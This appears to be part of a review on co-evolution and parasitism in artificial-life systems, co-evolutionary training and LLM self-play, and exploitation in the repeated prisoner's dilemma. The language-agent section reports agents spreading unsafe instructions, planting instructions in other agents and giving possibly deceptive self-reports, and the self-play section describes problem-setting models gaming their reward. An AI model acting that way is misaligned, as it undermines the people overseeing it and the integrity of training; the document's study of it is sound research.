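The growth equations track the numbers of hosts, parasites and partners, and mostly treat the behaviour of each kind as fixed. When programs copy themselves with occasional errors, their behaviour can change too, and some of a program's descendants may come to live off the others. Researchers have run populations of such programs since 1953. The programs are far simpler than AI models, and their behaviour depends heavily on the rules of their environment. But those rules are short enough to list, so researchers can distinguish the relations a designer built in from those that arose without being designed.

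### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first known experiments on artificial evolution at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He believed that copying and mutation alone could not explain how evolution began. He thought genes were once independent organisms that joined by symbiosis into a primitive chromosome, and that only the joined form could vary enough to evolve much further. To test this, he placed whole numbers, representing genes, in a row of up to 512 cells.

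Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) set out Barricelli's rules and rebuilt his system in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. At each step, the computer works out a new row of cells from the old one. It copies a number $n$ in cell $a$ to cell $a+n$ of the new row. If that cell held another number $m$ in the old row, the computer also copies $n$ to cell $a+m$, and it normally continues until a copy lands where the old row was empty. When two different numbers land in the same cell, the computer applies a rule that Barricelli called a norm. One norm leaves the cell empty, and another writes a new number calculated from the two, which serves as a mutation.

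A number that doesn't meet another leaves one copy per step, so it moves along the row without multiplying. Barricelli used "symbiosis" to mean the kind of encounter that produces extra copies. The table works through an invented example that starts with a 4 in cell 10 and a −3 in cell 14.

| Step | Cells that hold a 4 | Cells that hold a −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 7, 14 | 11 |
| 2 | 4, 11, 18 | 8 |
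| 3 | 1, 8, 15, 22 | 5 |

At every step, one of the 4s lands on the −3 and leaves an extra copy. The −3 lands on nothing and stays single, as it would if there were no 4s. This is commensalism, because the 4s benefit and the −3 is unaffected. Both sides gain only when the numbers in a group land on one another. Such groups formed in Barricelli's runs from random starting rows, including a string of fives, threes and ones that reproduced as a unit. He also reported parasitic strings, which could copy themselves only in the presence of a host string. The host did not always survive.

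Barricelli's rules let a number multiply only with a partner, but they did not specify the strings that formed or their parasites. When one norm applied to the whole row, a single simple string would take over and the row would settle into repetition. Using different norms in different stretches of the row kept it changing for longer.

When Ashford and colleagues reran Barricelli's system, scattered numbers again formed dense, repeating patterns, both in a row and on a two-dimensional grid. Barricelli had suggested the grid version but apparently never published it. Ashford and colleagues did not track individual strings over time, and they only outlined an experiment to test whether damaged strings repair themselves. The evidence for parasites is therefore still Barricelli's own description, and Ashford and colleagues say he lacked the resources to verify such properties rigorously.

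### How Tierra works

The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote one program that could already copy itself and let its descendants compete, rather than asking how copying began. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes his system, Tierra, which simulates a computer inside an ordinary one.

All the programs share one block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. A program can write only in its own stretch of memory and in the stretch it reserves for its next copy, but it can read and run instructions anywhere. Each program has its own simulated processor, and Tierra gives the processors short turns one after another. If every turn has the same length, shorter programs have an advantage because they need fewer turns to make a copy.

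Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts removing programs from the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and a program moves forward when one of its instructions causes an error. Tierra also introduces mutations by flipping a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions run, and by making a copying error about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

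The most important feature of Tierra was how one piece of code refers to another. Ordinary machine code uses a numerical address. A Tierra program instead marks a place with a short pattern built from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, written as 0 and 1. To reach a place marked 1100, the code gives the opposite pattern, 0011, and the processor goes to the nearest 1100 within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind to one another by matching shapes rather than by location. The nearest match may lie inside another program, in which case the processor runs that program's code.

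Ray's first program, the ancestor, has 80 instructions, 48 of which serve only as marks. It finds the marks at its own beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and reserves that much memory. It then calls its copy procedure to copy the instructions one at a time, and releases the copy as a separate program. After about 400,000 instructions have been executed, about 375 programs fill the memory.

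### From the ancestor to the cheaters

Ray found the following forms among the ancestor's descendants.

| Instructions | Form | How it copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | ancestor | with its own copy procedure |
| 45 | parasite | with a neighbour's copy procedure |
| 79 | resistant host | with its own procedure, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out beside it |
| 51 | second parasite | with a resistant host's copy procedure |
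| 80 | hyperparasite | with its own procedure and the processors of parasites |
| 61 | social program | only next to a program like itself |
| 27 | cheater | with processors that it captures between social programs |

A single flipped bit can produce the first parasite. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copy procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If an error changes that 1100 to 1110, the program finds an end mark too early and calculates its length as 45. Its offspring receives only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copy procedure. When the offspring calls that procedure, its processor finds the nearest 1100 in a neighbour and runs the code there. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

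The parasite runs the borrowed code on its own processor time, so the host loses nothing directly. Ray notes that the host suffers only from competition, because the shorter parasite copies itself faster and takes up memory. He calls these programs both parasites and commensals. The host's loss also depends on how Ray allotted turns on the processor, and he studied the ecology in detail only in runs where the allotment favoured short programs.

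The parasite, by contrast, depends completely on its host. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copy procedure within reach. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in the repeating cycles that Lotka and Volterra's equations predict. Evolution continued even without mutation, because parasites copied so inaccurately that they moved pieces of code between programs. To stop it, Ray also had to require exact copies.

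Parasites could help some programs at the expense of others. Ray ran 20 host types of different lengths together, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 types remained after 35 million, including the parasite. This is only one comparison, but it shows why a removal test on a single pair can miss effects on the rest of an ecosystem.

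In some runs, 79-instruction programs dominated for long periods, and parasites kept appearing without becoming established. Ray tested one of these programs by placing a parasite between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas beside the ancestor it persisted indefinitely. Later, a 51-instruction parasite invaded. It descended directly from the first parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant host and none could invade, so the added length alone does not explain its success. He did not know how the host resisted parasites or how the 51-instruction parasite overcame that resistance.

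This looks like co-evolution, but the 79-instruction programs may have spread for some other reason and just happened to be resistant to parasites. Finding out would require comparing runs with and without parasites.

The hyperparasite exploits parasites much more severely than parasites exploit their hosts. After an ordinary copy procedure, the parasite's processor returns to the parasite's own code. The hyperparasite's procedure instead sends the processor into the hyperparasite's code, where it runs the part that measures the program's position and length. The processor then holds the hyperparasite's measurements, so it copies the hyperparasite from then on. This relationship is fully parasitic because the parasite loses the processor time it needs to reproduce. The hyperparasite can copy itself unaided, so it did not need the parasites to survive, and it drove them to extinction.

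That left a population of close relatives, in which the social programs evolved. After making a copy, a social program jumps to a mark at the end of a program like itself. If a relative lies just before it in memory, the processor lands at the relative's end, runs off it and reaches the start of the first program. Without such a neighbour, copying fails. Ray thinks this arrangement spread because it let programs use shorter marks and so become 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, which saved copying time. But depending on neighbours also exposed the programs to the cheater, a 27-instruction program that sits between two social programs and captures the processor as it passes.

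Ray supplied the ancestor, limited the memory, let programs run their neighbours' code and prevented them from overwriting one another. Programs then evolved ways of exploiting their neighbours without his help. He did not find mutualism between two different kinds of program, but he showed that it was possible by cutting the ancestor into two programs of 46 and 64 instructions, each lacking something the other had. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable pair. Ray did not know whether such pairs ever evolved unaided. They may be less likely to evolve than parasites, because one flipped bit is enough to make a parasite, whereas this pair arises only if two programs that each supply what the other lacks end up close together.

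### Why parasites made hosts more complex

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran 50 populations of hosts with parasites and 50 without, a comparison that Tierra lacked. They used Avida, another system of self-copying programs.

A host in Avida gets the resources it needs to reproduce by performing a logic function, which takes one or two binary inputs and returns a binary output. The experiment allowed nine functions. The programs have only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and must build the other functions from it, so the smallest number of NANDs a function requires measures its complexity. NOT, which reverses its input, takes one. EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal, takes five, and the shortest known program for it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together exactly. Every population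 could perform NOT at the start, and harder functions provided no more resources than easy ones.

A parasite can infect a host if the two share at least one function, and it then takes 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Zaman and colleagues fixed that percentage, so the runs could not show how virulence evolves. The researchers also did not test how parasites arise. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida keeps free-living programs and parasites as separate kinds, and that neither can evolve into the other.

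| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| none | lowest; EQU evolved in 0 of 50 populations |
| evolving with the hosts | highest; EQU evolved in 17 of 50 |
| removed halfway through | above the runs without parasites, below those with evolving ones |
| frozen in the mix reached halfway through | the same |
| replayed from an earlier run | the same |
| one mutant picked at a time on each side | no different from runs without parasites |

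A host clearly benefits from abandoning a function that parasites share, but why it would move to a more complex one is less clear, since a complex function gives no general protection. A host and its parasite could in principle switch back and forth between two simple functions forever.

Zaman and colleagues found that the parasites prevented this by becoming generalists. Most hosts performed only one function, but individual parasites often performed four or five, including some that most hosts had given up. A host that went back to an old function therefore risked infection. Once the hosts had used up the simple functions, most of those that parasites did not yet perform were complex. The researchers tested this explanation in the runs shown in the last row of the table, where they picked one resistant host, then one parasite able to infect it, and so on for 50 rounds. With no population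 of parasites to preserve the ability to infect earlier hosts, the hosts became no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites.

The experiments with frozen and replayed parasites tested whether the two sides had to respond to each other. Replayed parasites changed over time just as they had in the original run, but not in response to the hosts they now faced. Those hosts became less complex than hosts with co-evolving parasites. This evidence is weakened by the fact that hosts wiped out the replayed parasites in 30 populations, compared with 12 in the original runs, and extinct parasites exert no pressure. The frozen parasites provide better evidence because they died out in only 3 of 49 populations, and their hosts were still much less complex than hosts with co-evolving parasites.

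The parasites also affected how easily hosts could change. Zaman and colleagues tried every possible single-instruction mutation in the most common host from each population. Mutations that exchanged one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The difference remained significant when the researchers compared only hosts that performed the same functions.

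The relation was still parasitism rather than mutualism, because an infected host lost most of its processor time. Complex functions can also evolve without parasites. In an earlier Avida experiment that had none, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when the researchers gave larger rewards for harder functions.

### Merging partners, and copiers that nobody wrote

Programs in Tierra and Avida do not normally join, so testing Barricelli's idea that separate organisms can merge into a new one requires a different kind of experiment. In *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*, Turney (2020) made merging an explicit operation. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells, and each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. Turney used a two-player version in which each player's starting pattern has its own colour, and the pattern that gains more live cells wins.

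A separate program handled all reproduction and selected patterns by their record of wins. In the simplest version, it copied 5-by-5 patterns with random changes. The second version let patterns grow or shrink, the third let two similar parents produce a mixed offspring, and the fourth occasionally fused two patterns. The fused patterns sat side by side with an empty column between them, and from then on they normally reproduced as one. Turney ran each version 12 times, with 100 generations of 200 births in each run.

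He then matched the best patterns against random ones with the same dimensions and proportion of live cells. By the last generation, patterns from the version with fusion won 93.6 per cent of these contests, significantly more than patterns from any other version. Size alone can't explain the wins, because both sides were equally large. But fused patterns became larger than the others, and a larger pattern has room for more useful structure.

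In these runs Turney's program fused patterns without checking whether either benefited. The comparison therefore shows that occasional merging produced stronger players, but not that the merged partners were mutualists. The partners' dependence was also built in, because once two patterns had fused, selection could no longer favour one half over the other unless a rare split discarded part of the pattern. A use for the combined structure, however, evolved without being programmed.

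Turney's experiments and Tierra both started with a means of copying that someone had supplied. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one, using random programs in a family of languages derived from Brainfuck, a programming language with very few commands. Ashford and colleagues recount that as the programs interacted, well-formed programs that copied themselves emerged, even though no rule rewarded any particular behaviour. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced the ancestry of pieces of code to see where the self-copying programs came from.

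Ashford and colleagues see a close parallel with Barricelli's strings, since nobody designed the copiers in either case. However, Barricelli built in rules that directly determine when a number gains an extra copy, while Agüera y Arcas and colleagues built in a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out each command. Their programs had to combine the commands into a way of copying.

### Language agents as artificial life

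*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) proposes groups of language-model agents as a new medium for artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in artificial systems. An agent could pass its system prompt, memory files and settings to its descendants, and edits to those files could act as mutations. The underlying model would stay the same. Researchers could then study, for instance, whether agents evolve, merge or divide up roles.

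They also review projects that already run such groups. In *Agents of Chaos*, six agents built on several models had persistent memory files and could contact one another through Discord and email. They shared useful procedures, but unsafe instructions and destructive behaviour also spread among them. An archive of several months of posts and comments from Moltbook, a social platform mainly for AI agents, includes spam, attempts to plant instructions in other agents, and replies in which some agents corrected such behaviour. In TerraLingua, agents have limited resources and finite lifespans, and later agents use the texts and other artefacts left by earlier ones.

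These projects show that text can spread through a group of agents, outlast the agent that wrote it and change what others do, without any change to a model's weights. This is a kind of inheritance, but it falls short of what happened in Tierra or Avida, because Najarro and colleagues report no case in which two lineages of agents each changed in response to the other. Spore.fun's design comes closest to evolution. Its agents can produce descendants that inherit parts of their configuration, and markets and online attention affect which ones continue. Najarro and colleagues describe how it is meant to work but give no measurements of what has evolved there.

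It is also much harder to tell which behaviours arise unprompted in these groups. Ray's ancestor contained nothing about parasites, which anyone can confirm by reading its 80 instructions. A language model is trained on human writing that is full of cheating, cooperation and rules of conduct, so an agent that cheats may be repeating a pattern from that writing. Najarro and colleagues say that a good experimental system must let researchers distinguish emergent results from artefacts, and accept that norms and roles in these groups depend partly on what the models learned in training.

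They expect language to help because researchers can read the agents' messages and question the agents directly, but they warn that agents' reports about themselves can be deceptive or incomplete. A comparison like the one in Avida would not rely on such reports. Researchers could freeze the prompts and memories of one group of agents, let a second group keep changing, and see whether the second group develops differently than it does when both groups can change.

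## Do models trained against or beside each other co-evolve?

Two AI systems trained together co-evolve if each keeps changing in response to the other, but not if one stays fixed while the other changes. Engineers have tried to produce co-evolution since at least 1990, because a system that faces ever better opponents may keep improving after a fixed set of tests would have stopped being useful.

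### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed sequence of exchanges. Each exchange compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Shorter networks make faster sorting programs and simpler circuits. For lists of 16 items, a method from 1962 needed 65 exchanges, and its inventors conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced this to 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Milton Green found a network with 60.

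Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, bred populations of 65,536 such networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network by how many lists from a random sample it sorted correctly, then kept the better half and recombined neighbouring networks, with occasional mutations. The best resulting network had 65 exchanges. Populations got stuck on designs that any small change made worse. The tests also stopped being useful, because after a few generations almost every network passed most of them.

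Hillis then let the tests evolve too. He called the networks hosts and the tests parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists, paired with the network at the same spot on a grid. Its score was the number of its lists that the network failed to sort. Whenever a faulty design became common, lists that exposed its fault spread, and the design lost its advantage. The best network evolved this way had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

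Both sides changed in this experiment, but it is weaker evidence for co-evolution than it looks. Hillis does not report the number of runs. He also tried tests that varied over time or across the grid without evolving, but gives no results for them, so some of the gain may have come from variety in the tests alone. The Avida experiment with replayed parasites included a similar comparison, and there the parasites' response to the current hosts did matter.

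The tests are parasites only by training score, because each test scores exactly when its host fails. They were still useful to an engineer who wanted a short network.

### The Red Queen effect

We can measure a sorting network by counting its exchanges, but most co-evolving systems have no such outside measure. Their scores come from contests with their current opponents. If predators and prey both get faster at the same rate, the predators catch as many prey as before. The Red Queen effect is this pattern in which both sides keep changing while their relative success stays level. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

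The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the idea in 1973, after finding that species within a group went extinct at a constant rate, although later species should have survived better if species simply accumulated useful adaptations. He suggested that an improvement in one species makes the surroundings worse for the others, which then adapt in turn.

The effect makes progress hard to measure. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) explain that researchers cannot tell from scores against current opponents whether two populations are improving, cycling or changing at random. A researcher with saved copies can play today's individuals against their opponents' ancestors. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced plots of such contests in 1995. Of the 22 plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found in published work, 8 showed progress, 4 showed none and 10 showed an irregular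 patchwork. They then produced the same patchwork in simulations of rock-paper-scissors and found that it could come from either irregular cycles or random drift.

Beating an opponent's ancestors doesn't prove general skill, because those ancestors all come from one lineage. Miconi and Channon argue in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* for contests between individuals from separate runs. A fixed set of opponents that played no part in training also tests general skill.

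### How co-evolution fails

Rock–paper–scissors illustrates a failure of co-evolution called cycling. If one population comes to favour paper, the other does better by playing scissors. The first then does better with rock, and the second with paper. In one of Cartlidge and Bullock's simulations, a full cycle took about 40 generations. Each change helped against current opponents, but the later players were no better than their ancestors.

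Disengagement happens when one population always beats the other. Every winner gets a perfect score and every loser gets zero, so selection can't favor any member of either population over another. Both populations then change at random and can lose abilities. This is most likely when one side's task is easier. At the start of Hillis's experiment, for example, it was much easier to find a list that was hard to sort than to build a network that could sort it.

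Populations can also settle into what researchers call a mediocre stable state, in which neither side gains from a small change although both are far from their best. *Caring versus Sharing*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, describes populations that split into several poor strategies that are stable in combination. The risk is greater when both sides gain from one side's success. For example, if a problem-setting model earned reward for every question a solving model got right, it could keep asking for the sum of two and two, and both would receive full reward.

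### A game that spirals outward

Cycling can occur in a game with only two numbers. One player controls $x$ and tries to minimize the product $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and tries to maximize it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

AI developers usually train models by gradient steps. Each player makes a small move in the direction that would help it fastest if the other stood still. If both move at once with step size $\eta$, their new positions are

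$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 per cent. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$, so players that started at distance 1 are now at distance $\sqrt{2.70} \approx 1.64$.

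| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

After 63 steps, the players have circled the equilibrium once and are further from it than when they began. Although both have adapted to each other at every step, neither is closer to the best it could do.

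A generative adversarial network is a pair of models, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Both models change during training, and each provides the other's training signal, much as Hillis's networks and tests did. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) use the game between the two models to explain why these networks are hard to train.

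The order of moves makes a large difference. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new position, they keep circling but stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium, and their average position approaches it. Another remedy, extrapolation, calculates where a normal step would take both players, finds the best directions from there, and then moves the players in those directions from their original positions. With a step size of $\eta$, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, so 100 steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance from 1 to about 0.61.

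The gains on real images were smaller. Gidel and colleagues used averaging and extrapolation to improve two standard measures of image quality by 4 to 6 per cent over an earlier method. Their theory assumes that an equilibrium exists, which may not be true for large neural networks.

### Old opponents and milder parasites

Another way to limit cycling is to keep an archive of past champions, often called a hall of fame, and score each newcomer against them too. A player that has switched from rock to scissors to beat today's paper players will lose to the rock players in the archive.

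An archive makes a population good at beating opponents from its own history, but that history may contain only a narrow range of opponents. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without an archive. With the archive, newer individuals beat their ancestors more reliably, but in some contests they lost to individuals that had evolved without it.

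For disengagement, Cartlidge and Bullock propose weakening the parasites on purpose. They first express each parasite's wins as a fraction $x$ of the wins of the most successful parasite in its generation. Its chance of reproducing then depends on

$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which is largest at $x = \lambda$. The number $\lambda$ therefore sets how often a parasite should win.

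| Parasite's wins, relative to the best | Fitness if $\lambda = 1$ | Fitness if $\lambda = 0.75$ | Fitness if $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | **1.00** |
| 75% | 0.94 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 100% | **1.00** | 0.89 | 0.00 |

They tested this in a game between strings of 100 zeros and ones, where the string with more ones wins. Mutation produced a one three times out of four in parasites but only half the time in hosts, which gave the parasites an advantage. In a typical run with $\lambda = 1$, the parasites more than once pulled so far ahead that the populations disengaged, the second time for about 250 generations. Both drifted back towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts. With $\lambda = 0.75$, where selection did not favour parasites that won every contest, the populations stayed engaged and both ended up with more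 ones.

If the parasites are too mild, however, they put too little pressure on the hosts, and both populations tend to stall short of the best result. The benefit of milder parasites also depends on population size. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock found that milder parasites clearly improved sorting networks for 13 items in populations of 25, but the advantage shrank in populations of 50 and 100. That fits the explanation, since it is less likely in a large population that every member will beat all its opponents. They call these results suggestive rather than conclusive. In populations as large as Hillis's, milder parasites might have made little difference.

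### Parts that work only together

In cooperative co-evolution, the partners succeed or fail together, whereas in the examples so far one side gained when the other failed. Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong developed the method in the 1990s for problems that divide into parts. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes their aim as evolving solutions with a modular structure. Each part evolves in a separate population, or species. A part has no score of its own, so the computer combines it with parts from the other species and gives it the score of the whole solution. All the species change, and a change in one can alter which members of the others do best.

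This way of scoring can make a part dependent on the partners it evolved with. In an invented example with two species, writers store data in format A or B, and readers expect one of those formats. The table shows the score of each combination.

| | Reader expects A | Reader expects B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer uses A | 10 | 2 |
| Writer uses B | 2 | 8 |

If a fraction $q$ of the writers use A, a reader that expects A scores $2 + 8q$ on average, and a reader that expects B scores $8 - 6q$. Format A is better for a reader only when $q$ exceeds $3/7$, or about 43 per cent. The same threshold applies to writers. If both species start with 40 per cent using A, selection favours B in both, and A disappears even though two A partners would score more than two B partners.

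The surviving readers now depend on writers that use B. When one of these readers is paired with a writer from the better A system, the reader's score drops from 8 to 2. The low score is evidence that the two have separate histories, and we can infer little from it about the writer's quality.

One remedy is to score each part by its best result with any partner instead of its average result. A reader that expects A would then get 10 if it was paired with at least one writer that used A. But in complex tasks, it is very hard to estimate how well a part would do with its ideal partner.

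### One model sets problems and another solves them

In self-play, a model trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) traces its successes from checkers and backgammon to Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II. The rules of these games determine who won. A model that writes its own questions in ordinary language has no such rules for judging answers, so it needs some other way to check them.

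*Absolute Zero* (2025) solves this with computer code. A single language model proposes small programming tasks and then attempts them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the environment validates each task and produces a correct solution. The model then receives one reward for the quality of its tasks and another for the accuracy of its answers. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), the skills carried over strongly to mathematics, although every training task was code.

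The proposer and the solver share weights here, so a training step that makes the model better at solving can also change what it proposes. The two roles adapt to each other, but only one model is changing, so nobody could freeze one role's weights while training the other.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with two copies of a model and trains them in turn, one as the problem-setter and one as the solver, so each can change separately. The solver attempts each question several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct, without a program to check it. The setter's reward depends on how consistent the solver's answers are, and is highest for questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

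That is also where the labels are least reliable. Suppose the solver makes nine attempts at a question, and all its wrong attempts give the same answer. The most common answer is right 73 per cent of the time if each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only 27 per cent of the time if that chance is 40 per cent. Labels are more often right when the wrong attempts are spread over many answers. But as the setter moves on to harder questions, more labels will tend to be wrong, and training on them can make the solver more consistent without making it more accurate.

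Improvement also stops because the setter stops providing useful problems. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in R-Zero. The setter stagnated early, at about the point where earlier work had found the solver stopped improving. Standard diversity measures did not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) offers an explanation: the wording of the questions can keep changing while the range of skills they exercise narrows.

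Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that over long runs the setter learns to exploit its reward by producing artificially complicated problems that score well but don't help the solver improve. The relationship begins as mutualism but becomes parasitic, because the setter gains reward while the solver wastes its training on these problems.

Several successors to these systems bring in help from outside the pair:

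- *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the setter examples written by people, and trains the solver on questions of medium difficulty from both sources.
- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a setter and a solver that start from the same model and use a search tool. As the solver improves, simple questions earn the setter less, which pushes it towards questions that take more steps.
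- *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the setter and the solver.

Bailey and colleagues also add a third role, a guide that scores each new problem by how relevant it is to the unsolved target problems and how natural it looks. They tested this in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Their method took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which their strongest ordinary training method stopped improving. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each.

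This is good evidence that self-play can continue well past the usual plateau when something outside the models checks the answers. Lean rules out false labels, but the method still relies on the guide, which is the same language model in another role, to judge whether a problem is worth solving.

### Evolving programs against earlier winners

Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and compete to crash one another. Unlike the programs in Tierra, warriors can overwrite one another's code.

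The run starts with one warrior. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and a search procedure keeps those that do best against the winners of all earlier rounds. The search also keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, so that no single design takes over too soon. At the end of the round, the best warrior joins the list of opponents.

Evolving warriors against a single opponent produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or draw with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but on average each could beat or draw with only 27.9 per cent.

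When the search ran for many rounds against a changing set of opponents, the warriors became more general. The researchers measured this by testing them against 317 human-written warriors, a fixed set of opponents that avoids the Red Queen problem. One of the strongest warriors beat or drew with about 85 per cent of the human-written ones. Average performance rose over the rounds even when each new warrior faced only the previous winner.

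The archive's clearest effect was to reduce cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three warriors, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77 per cent fewer when new warriors faced up to ten earlier winners instead of one. An archive also slows Red Queen dynamics, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opposition than the last.

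Digital Red Queen is a one-sided arms race within a single line of descent. New warriors adapt to old ones, but the old ones don't change, and neither do GPT-4.1 mini's weights. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future versions could let many warriors adapt to one another at once, which would be full co-evolution and might bring back some of the cycles that the archive removed.

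## When do AI agents cooperate, and when do they exploit one another?

In the training methods above, an engineer decided in advance whether one model's success would help or hurt another. Agents that meet after deployment often work for different operators, and what each gains depends on how both behave over many exchanges. Game theorists study such situations with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough for them to define exploitation exactly.

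### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each of many rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two coding agents supply each other with modules. An agent cooperates by testing a module before handing it over and defects by skipping the test. The table shows the payoffs that game theorists use most often.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
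| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

In any single round, A does better by defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true of B, so two players who consider only the current round get 1 each when they could have had 3. Repetition changes this because a player can reward or punish what the other did last time. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

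Mutual defection is a reasonable baseline for applying the sign table to this game, since it gives the payoffs when neither player does anything for the other. Two players who always cooperate each gain 2 points per round over that baseline, which is mutualism. If A always defects and B always cooperates, A gains 4 points per round and B loses 1, which is parasitism.

The game also shows how exploitation differs from a failure to coordinate. When agents fail to coordinate, both could do better under another available outcome, such as getting 3 each instead of 1 each. An agent that exploits another would get less if they moved to equal terms. Judging whether the exploitation is deliberate requires further evidence about how the agent chose, such as plans it wrote before acting.

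### Extortion

Always defecting is a crude way to exploit a partner, because a partner that learns will stop cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that take an unequal share while still giving the partner a reason to cooperate. With the payoffs above, such a strategy forces the long-run average scores to satisfy

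$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

where $s_X$ is the extorter's score, $s_Y$ is the partner's, and $\chi$ is the extortion factor. If $\chi = 3$, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

The extorter only has to remember the last round. One strategy with a factor of 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
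|---|---|
| both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| the extorter cooperated, the partner defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| the extorter defected, the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| both defected | 0 |

Against a partner who always cooperates, only the first and third rows matter. Let $c$ be the long-run share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. It must satisfy

$$c = \tfrac{11}{13}\,c + \tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-c),$$

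which gives $c = 7/11$. The extorter therefore gets 3 points in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 points in the other four, while the partner gets 3 points in seven and nothing in four:

$$s_X = \tfrac{7\times 3 + 4\times 5}{11} \approx 3.73, \qquad s_Y = \tfrac{7\times 3 + 4\times 0}{11} \approx 1.91.$$

The same calculation for other partners shows why cooperating is still the partner's best choice.

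| Partner's behaviour | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cooperates in half the rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score without considering the other player's reasons. They simulated ten such players against an extorter with a factor of 5, and all ten ended up cooperating fully, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. An AI agent trained by trial and error against a partner with fixed weights would be an evolutionary player. A longer memory would not help it, because for any strategy that uses older rounds, there is one that ignores them and gives the extorter the same score.

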